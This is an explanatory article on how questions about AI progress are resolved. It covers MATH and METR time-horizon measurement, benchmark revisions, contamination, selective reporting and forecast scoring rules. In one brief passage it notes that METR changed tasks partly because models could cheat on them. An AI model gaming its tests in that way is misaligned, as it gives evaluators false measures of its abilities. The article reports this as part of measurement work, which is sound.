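MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems that a system has to answer without multiple-choice options. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score on MATH as of 30 June in each of the next four years. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes this quantity as the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system", subject to further rules such as a ban on training on the test problems.

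Even "accuracy on MATH" is ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, the test set has 5,000 problems, but Epoch AI runs only the 1,324 hardest, with a fixed prompt. Its score therefore measures something different from the score of a developer who ran the whole set.

In the first year, the verdict on one forecast depended on the exact resolution date. The crowd had predicted a best score of 12.7%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, notes that Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If the result had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked somewhat too optimistic about AI, when in fact they had been far too pessimistic. Steinhardt had heard that the timing was a coincidence. Organisers can't prevent such coincidences, but asking about several dates, as this contest did, makes the overall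 verdict depend less on any one date.

In the second year, the official answer was 69.6%, from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by OpenAI researchers. The paper also described a method of choosing between candidate solutions that improved performance by about another 10%, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the researchers had trained the system on data the rules did not allow. Anyone who read only the paper's headline result could therefore have picked the wrong answer.

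The dispute over tools began soon afterwards, when a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with Code Interpreter, a feature that lets the model write and run programs. The result came too late for the 2023 question but mattered for the later dates. The reader found nothing in the text of Steinhardt's Metaculus question that excluded such a result.

Someone who had helped to collect human scores on MATH replied that calculators and scripts did not count. The human contestants had worked without calculators, and the problems were designed to be solved that way. With a program, a system can solve some problems by trying 1,000 possible answers until one works, which tests whether it can write a simple script but gives little evidence of problem-solving ability. The same person accepted calculators on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

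This is a good argument for the rule, but the rule was in the wrong place. Somebody had stated it in early 2022 in a comment under a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best score by 2025. A forecaster who read only the criteria for Steinhardt's question could reasonably have expected Code Interpreter to count. Banning tools makes sense for measuring mathematical reasoning, and allowing them makes sense for finding out what AI can do for its users, but forecasters need to know which rule applies before they answer.

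Finally, someone has to resolve the question. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve that August, but it was still unresolved in October.

### When the source disappears

AI Digest's organisers had to void their 2025 question on persuasion, because OpenAI no longer rated that risk. Nobody's forecast on it counted.

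Treating the missing rating as a low one would have rewarded people who thought AI was bad at persuasion, even though only company policy had changed. The criteria could instead have included a fallback, such as the last rating OpenAI published or the judgement of a named outside evaluator. A fallback allows the question to be settled but may change what it measures, because an outside evaluator might use a different standard.

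If organisers void a question whenever the company stops publishing ratings, a sensible forecaster gives the probability of a high rating assuming that ratings continue. A policymaker who wants to know whether a public warning will appear also needs the probability that the company will keep publishing, which organisers could ask about in a separate question.

Few long tournaments resolve every question quickly and unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviews 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Some of the rest were not yet due, since the longest had horizons of more than six years.

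### What the interface allows forecasters to say

Forecasters can answer only in the form the website allows. On Hypermind, which hosted Steinhardt's contest, they gave a curve showing how likely they thought each score was, and for some questions the site limited how wide the curve could be.

If a forecasting site limits how much uncertainty people can enter, it can make a forecaster look badly overconfident. The crowd's central forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was about 57%, and the result was about 68%. A forecaster who agreed with the 57% but was very unsure, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would have given a 14% chance of 68% or more, assuming a normal, bell-shaped curve. If the site limited the standard deviation to 5 points, that chance would fall to about 1%.

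Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote "Why is the max SD so low???" in notes on the MMLU question, referring to the limit on a forecast's standard deviation. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2022 review, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a higher limit would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval. On MATH, Lifland had not reached the limit but would have liked to combine several curves, as Metaculus allows, which suits someone who expects either very little progress or a breakthrough. Lifland was 90% sure that, even with combined curves, the MATH result would have been above the top of Lifland's 90% interval.

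The interface explains only some of the forecasters' surprise. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software with no such limit. The 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The background information shown with a question also affects forecasts. One Hypermind participant recalled that the site showed current scores, and suspected that this pulled poorly informed forecasters towards low numbers. In one question, LEAP told panellists that generative AI currently assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' cautious forecast of 9% was more than four times the figure they had seen, but only about twice the revised one. Panellists who reasoned in multiples of the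 starting figure might have answered differently had they been given the later estimate.

### Asking what a panel will say

Organisers can't use a leaderboard to settle whether AGI has arrived. For outcomes like this, they can ask forecasters to predict what a panel of people will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a related method called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. This lets organisers score forecasts on questions that would take decades to settle or could never be settled objectively.

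LEAP's AGI question depends on whether more than half of its panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. These details give the panel specific criteria, but they are easily left out when the definition is summarised. A footnote in the institute's own summary instead describes AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

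LEAP is planned to run until 2028, so if AGI arrives around 2050, someone will have to assemble a panel to confirm it.

The greater risk is that readers will mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of the event. LEAP's organisers did this themselves. In the first round, they asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each of their three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the paper's first release, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented this predicted share of votes as a probability, writing of "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario.

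A commenter called Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. Take someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect the panel to say "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel will say "rapid" is then

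0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

A prediction of vote share is different again. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. By that reasoning the share will be either 90% or 20%, and the best single answer depends on the scoring. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average weighted by probability, 36%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two.

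The calculation also works backwards. If this person's best prediction of the vote share were LEAP's 23%, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, where p is their probability of rapid progress, so p would be about 4%. The predicted vote share and the probability are sure to match only if the forecaster expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

Few panellists probably did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panellists were being asked. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the panellists thought they were answering, so rewording the report can't fully fix the result.

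The institute corrected the wording. The revised paper says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be counted and forecasts of it scored. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that even someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what the other experts will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

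titotal's remedy is to ask people directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask separately what the panel will say. Only the second answer can be scored, but the first is the one most readers want. For a question as prominent as this, the extra minute of a panellist's time seems well spent.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. A panellist who expected much less progress than the slow scenario describes could still only choose "slow".

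### Letting AI write and settle the questions

Tournaments need many good questions, and writing them takes a lot of work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents do most of this work. They started with 2,500 short texts, mainly news articles. An agent with web access read each text and proposed between one and seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. Another agent gave each question precise criteria. Further agents then checked whether each question was interesting, unambiguous and possible for an AI to settle. Keeping only questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine.

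The questions covered events between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

To measure the errors, an expert forecaster settled 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been annulled because the data was unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. The system had also resolved four questions wrongly, giving the wrong answer to two and failing to annul two others. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of the questions were unusable and 4.9% of the resolutions were wrong. These rates are 4/102 and 5/102, rather than 3/100 and 4/100, because the method in effect adds one success and one failure to the sample.

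Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues describe their system as better, but the evidence is weak. The uncertainty range for their 3.9% is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the system's questions also rejected about 8% as ambiguous or flawed, and thought another 17% trivial or uninteresting. The questions were mostly about politics, courts and markets, and all resolved within about three months. Questions on AI milestones could be harder to write well because they involve disputes over tools and training data.

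The system was worst at recognising that a question had no valid answer. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, while the hand-checked sample suggests that around 50 should have been annulled. All five annulments came from the Claude agent. The Gemini agents tended to trust snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. One question asked whether a US government page had listed any grants during a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page and gave an answer because the page's last update fell within the period. Claude, depending on its instructions, either looked up archived copies from the right dates or reported that the answer could not be verified.

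Agents also had difficulty with databases that require filling in a form, with figures in long PDF files, and with proving that an obscure event had not happened. Newer models may have fewer of these problems. Human checking is still worthwhile for now, but it is slow. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, which would come to about 325 hours for the full set. It would take less time for people to check only the questions on which the agents disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors the agents share. People would still have to decide questions such as whether a MATH score achieved with Code Interpreter should count, because that depends on what the organisers want to find out.

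## Where does the data that settles the questions come from?

Organisers usually settle questions with data from a leaderboard, a research group's database or a company's announcement rather than testing AI systems themselves, so a mistake in the source affects every forecaster's score. The sources differ mainly in who runs the tests and who decides what to publish.

| Kind of source | Who runs the AI system | What it provides |
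|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | The company that built it | The earliest figures, often on release day, under conditions the company chose |
| Benchmark owners' leaderboards | The owner, or developers who send in results | Scores on one test under its owner's rules |
| Independent testers, such as Artificial Analysis | The tester | Scores for many models tested in the same way |
| METR | METR | The length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete |
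| Epoch AI's benchmark database | Epoch AI for some tests, other groups for the rest | Scores on many benchmarks, and an index that combines them |

These sources overlap. Epoch AI's database page *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so a match between the two confirms only that Epoch AI copied the number correctly. The page also describes a model's horizon as the longest task the model can complete, which isn't METR's definition. An organiser who copied that description into the resolution criteria would be asking about something other than what METR measures.

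For years, Papers with Code was a convenient source for many benchmarks. The free website listed the best published scores and linked to the research behind them. Forecasting questions, including many on Metaculus, cited its tables. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offered a page of trending papers in its place, which doesn't list the best scores.

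Saved copies of Papers with Code can still show the best score listed before the closure. They can't settle a question about a later date, so its organisers have to search the literature, choose another source or void the question. The tables were never complete, and volunteers helped to maintain them, so a missing result could mean that nobody had added it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

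METR's time horizon is harder to understand than a benchmark score, and METR has revised it several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original method, which started with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A longer one, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

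METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If two people took 30 minutes and two hours, the length is one hour. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated how long those would take.

Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, with software that let it run programs and use other tools. A computer scored the attempts. Where a task allowed partial scores, METR counted an attempt as a success if its score reached a threshold based on human performance.

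Finally, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Using natural logarithms, a curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), which gives 60/75 = 80%, 60/120 = 50% and 60/300 = 20%. The 50% horizon is one hour. Solving for t with p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

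For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A question about "METR's time horizon" that doesn't state the success rate therefore has two very different answers.

A one-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a person an hour. The AI usually finishes them much faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the result doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything a person does in an hour.

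A model's measured horizon also depends on which people are timed. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times could have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks that AI can do in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with METR-style time horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts based on METR's chart, but it may equally show that work inside a company is messier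 than METR's tasks, which METR has long acknowledged. In either case, people who write forecasting questions about time horizons need to specify whose measurement will settle them.

### Why the newest models are the hardest to measure

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the model sometimes fails. For the best models, these are very long tasks, which are expensive to write and time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

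When a suite has few long tasks, luck on two of them can more than double a model's estimated horizon or cut it by more than half. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and a model solves five. With β = 1, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If it had solved seven, the horizon would be 16 × 7/3 ≈ 37 hours, and if it had solved three, 16 × 3/7 ≈ 7 hours. METR's actual fit also uses shorter tasks, but if a model solves nearly all of those, they add little information about where its success rate drops to 50%.

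The uncertainty in METR's published results is about as large. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new results, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Organisers could still have settled a question about whether a model had reached eight hours, but not one about 24 or 40 hours.

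The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out people who failed a task, although their failures suggest that the task is harder than the successful times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

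Doubling times were much more stable in that analysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overestimates how long all its tasks take people, every model's horizon is too long by a similar proportion, but the rate of growth stays the same. Kwa and colleagues also had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time as well.

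*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, found that task length is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon may therefore not represent the same gain in ability at every point on METR's scale. Forecasters who extend a straight line through the whole history assume that the gain is the same throughout.

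### When the past changes

METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty, models could cheat or a human completion time needed correcting. It also changed the estimates for models METR had already measured.

| Model | 50% horizon on the first suite | 50% horizon on the second suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
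| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

A question asking whether GPT-5 could complete three-hour tasks half the time would have resolved no on the first suite and yes on the second. METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but a yes-or-no question resolves on the central estimate, however wide the interval.

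Cotra published a forecast for the end of 2026 that started from METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. Fifteen days later, METR raised that figure to 5 hours 20 minutes.

The doubling time also changed, even though it is the more stable number. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, or from about 3.6 months to 2.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. AI Digest closed entries to its 2026 survey, which asks about the doubling time, four days before the revision came out. A revision of this size could change which range Manifold's market on that question resolves to.

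In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explained later that month that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. It also noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as fewer tasks remained that models could fail.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the first suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff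 considered none of the results useful.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks used to measure METR's horizon have changed again, so anyone settling a question about that horizon at the end of 2026 has to know which version of the measure the question refers to.

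### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

Benchmarks come and go, and no model has taken all of them, so a plain average of scores would depend on which tests each model happened to take. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results on a single scale instead. It uses a form of item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope a that describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The expected score is

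σ(a × (C − D)).

Suppose models A and B both took one benchmark, scoring 50% and 80%, but only B took a second, harder one, scoring 20%. If both slopes are 1, A's ability equals the first benchmark's difficulty, and B's ability is 1.39 higher. The second benchmark's difficulty is another 1.39 above B's ability, which puts it 2.77 above A's, so A should score σ(−2.77), or about 6%, on it. With enough shared benchmarks, the same reasoning can place models released years apart on one scale.

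This assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes.

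Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166 on 23 October. The change may come from additional test results or a different method. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

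Even a two-point difference can matter when a question asks for the year's highest score, as AI Digest's 2026 survey does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record as of 11 November was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2.

### Two answers from 2025

AI Digest's 2025 survey shows how much the answer that settles a question can depend on who measured it and how. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning problems, on which a score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied with a problem and 1 matches human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the official result was 1.13, so the forecast looks nearly perfect.

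The official result came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if tested, in which case the forecast was too low.

The two missing problems could also have changed the score in either direction. Gemini averaged 1.13 on the other five. If it had scored 0.6 on each missing problem, its average over all seven would have been 0.98, and if it had scored 1.5 on each, 1.24. The highest possible score is about 1.82 for the full set, but it could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 for five problems, depending on which two are missing. The 1.13 is a reasonable estimate, but it can't show that the forecasters were right to within a few hundredths.

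Epoch AI first published 66.3% as the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, then revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The revised score was also above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks, so the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether AI would beat the students by the end of 2025 would have changed from no to yes.

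Even that comparison is doubtful, because the students and the best AI system of late 2025 did not take quite the same test. OSWorld's owners altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten the instructions for another 10%. About 10% of tasks also use live data from the web, so their difficulty can change without anyone editing them.

### Leaked questions, chosen results and hidden models

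Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a test on its own but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. A forecaster who correctly judged the model's ability and predicted 40% would then lose to one who overestimated it and predicted 52%. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests.

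Keeping the questions secret helps only if the companies being tested don't have them. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public did not learn of this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known either. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and accepted that it should have been more open. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

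OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the model's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%. The two could have used different problems, given the model different amounts of computing power or run it with different supporting software, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. It affected the 2025 survey because forecasters saw a starting score of 24%, based on OpenAI's figure, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's result of 40.7%. Progress over the year was 17 points from the starting score forecasters saw, but 22 points from Epoch AI's own figure for o3.

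METR found similar differences when it changed the software it uses to run tests. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of the difference was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

Such differences matter less when a result clears a threshold easily. On the day of the model's release in September, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that it had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. No plausible difference in set-up would bring that below 85%, the threshold in the Manifold question described earlier. If the score had been 86%, organisers would have had to wait for someone else to run the test.

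Developers also choose which results to publish. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is often the first benchmark in Anthropic's announcements, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. By contrast, many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the hacking test, because these would attract scrutiny. This was probably one reason the median forecast was only 62% when the result was 82%.

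A company that tests several versions of a model can choose to publish only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions on a leaderboard where scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 15 points above its true level.

LM Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and did not release it to the public. LM Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LM Arena tested it. A forecasting question about each company's best-ranked model could therefore have resolved on a system that the public could not use.

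Trackers also miss models that companies haven't released. METR's policy is to publish a horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It doesn't test every public model. In August 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. A full evaluation typically takes one to two weeks or more, so a model released in late December might not have a result by year's end.

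Even an evaluator with inside access may be unable to publish everything it finds. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An organiser could use those conclusions to settle a question, but forecasters who disagreed could not check most of the evidence behind them.

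### Making the answers more reliable

The simplest precaution is to save a copy of the source on the closing date, including the benchmark version, task list and test conditions. METR makes this fairly easy because its results page still shows the original horizons alongside the revised ones, and it publishes data for both. Question writers could include the phrase "according to Time Horizon 1.1" to avoid any argument about the November update.

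But a fixed version can become useless before the question resolves. Time Horizon 1.1 can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models have passed that. If a tracker tests some of the same models on both the old and new versions, as METR did with 14 models in January, organisers can see how much of a change comes from the new tasks.

Tournaments also need a rule about corrections. They could accept any correction that the source publishes within, say, 30 days of the closing date and ignore later ones. This would delay scores by a month, but it would give the source time to fix a mistake like the one on OSWorld, and forecasters would know in advance which number counts.

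A fallback should name specific sources in order. "Epoch AI's own test, then Artificial Analysis's, then the developer's report" leaves less to argue about than "another credible source". Sources can report different results, as happened with o3's two FrontierMath scores, so the starting figure shown to forecasters should come from the first source on the list.

Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test questions under strict access controls, tests that change every month, and tests that a computer generates afresh for each run. However, outsiders can't look for errors in questions they can't see. Outside audits may help. Epoch AI began auditing benchmarks in the autumn of 2026 (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a batch of reviews published that October, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others. These eight may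 not be typical, but organisers would do well to check for such a review before they build a question around a benchmark.

Independence is harder to arrange. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about, and want funding for long-term AI testing to go to groups outside the leading laboratories. But these groups often need the laboratories' cooperation and sometimes their money, as with FrontierMath.

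The people who forecast and measure AI progress also come from the same small community. Cotra, who finished third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, had joined METR by March 2026, and METR's figures are relevant to Cotra's published forecasts for the year. Nothing suggests this has affected any result. Still, a tournament with prizes could reasonably bar a resolution source's staff from competing on questions it settles, and ask those who announce the answers to disclose any payments from the companies involved.

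## How are forecasts scored, and do the prizes reward honesty?

Once the source has supplied an answer, the organisers score every forecast. Under the usual scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Prizes can remove this incentive, because someone who wants to finish first may have a better chance if they exaggerate. Exaggeration helps more when there are fewer questions, and tournaments on AI rarely have many that resolve soon.

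### Scoring a single forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the two squared errors in the Brier score are always equal, so many researchers count only one, which halves every score and leaves the rankings unchanged. In this version, a forecaster who gives an event probability q scores (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose you believe the probability is p but report q. Your expected score is

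p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

You can't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p, so honesty gives the best expected score. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) uses the same identity, but with p as the true probability. The first term is then bad luck that affects everyone equally, and the second is the forecaster's own error.

Some scoring rules look reasonable but don't reward honesty. One would give forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on what happened, with higher scores better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the roll of a fair die. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

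The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave that outcome 100% gets the best possible score, zero. This rule also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score.

Numeric forecasts need a different rule. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a numeric question as a long series of yes-or-no questions, asking at each value x whether the result will be x or less. It adds up the Brier scores along the scale:

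CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx.

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be x or less. I(x) is 1 if the result was x or less, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone thinks a benchmark score has a 70% chance of being 60 and a 30% chance of being 40. If the result is 60, F was 0.3 between 40 and 60 when it should have been 0, so the CRPS is 0.3² × 20 = 1.8. If the result is 40, F should have been 1 over that range, so the CRPS is 0.7² × 20 = 9.8, which is a worse score because lower is better.

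The table compares the three rules. In the CRPS column, the forecast is the probability of 60 rather than 40.

| Forecast | Right or wrong | Brier score | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | 0.09 | −0.36 | 1.8 |
| 70% | Wrong | 0.49 | −1.20 | 9.8 |
| 99% | Right | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.002 |
| 99% | Wrong | 0.98 | −4.61 | 19.6 |
| 99.9% | Wrong | 0.998 | −6.91 | 20.0 |

The penalty for giving 99% to an event that doesn't happen is twice the penalty for giving it 70% under the Brier score, but nearly four times under the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty is also almost the same at 99% as at 99.9%. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare, important events, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

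However, a single mistake can ruin a forecaster's total score. In a 2024 contest between AI systems, one system gave a 1% chance to an event that the median system put at 62%. The event happened, and the system lost 383 points on that question, according to Metaculus.

CRPS accounts for how far off a forecast was. The 70% forecaster's CRPS would have been 21.8 if the benchmark score in the example had turned out to be 80, and 41.8 if it had been 100. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave the result, so someone who thought anything above 60 was practically impossible gets about the same score for a result of 65 as for 100. Metaculus adds a little probability across the whole range so that nobody can get a score of minus infinity.

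When forecasters give only percentiles, organisers can use a quantile score. For a 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the result is above the forecast and 0.25 for each point it is below. If the forecast was 60, a result of 70 gives a penalty of 7.5 and a result of 50 gives a penalty of 2.5. Forecasters can therefore expect the smallest penalty if they name the number that they think the result has a 75% chance of staying below.

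Scoring rules that reward honesty can still rank forecasters' accuracy differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 70% and two forecasters who say 90% and 51%. On average, the one who said 51% does better under the Brier score, while the one who said 90% does better under the spherical score, which also rewards honesty. Organisers should therefore announce the rule before anyone forecasts. As Metaculus points out, once the results are in, it is usually possible to find a method that supports the conclusion you prefer.

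### Comparing forecasters with chance and with each other

Metaculus converts logarithmic scores into two more readable numbers. The baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × (1 + log₂ q),

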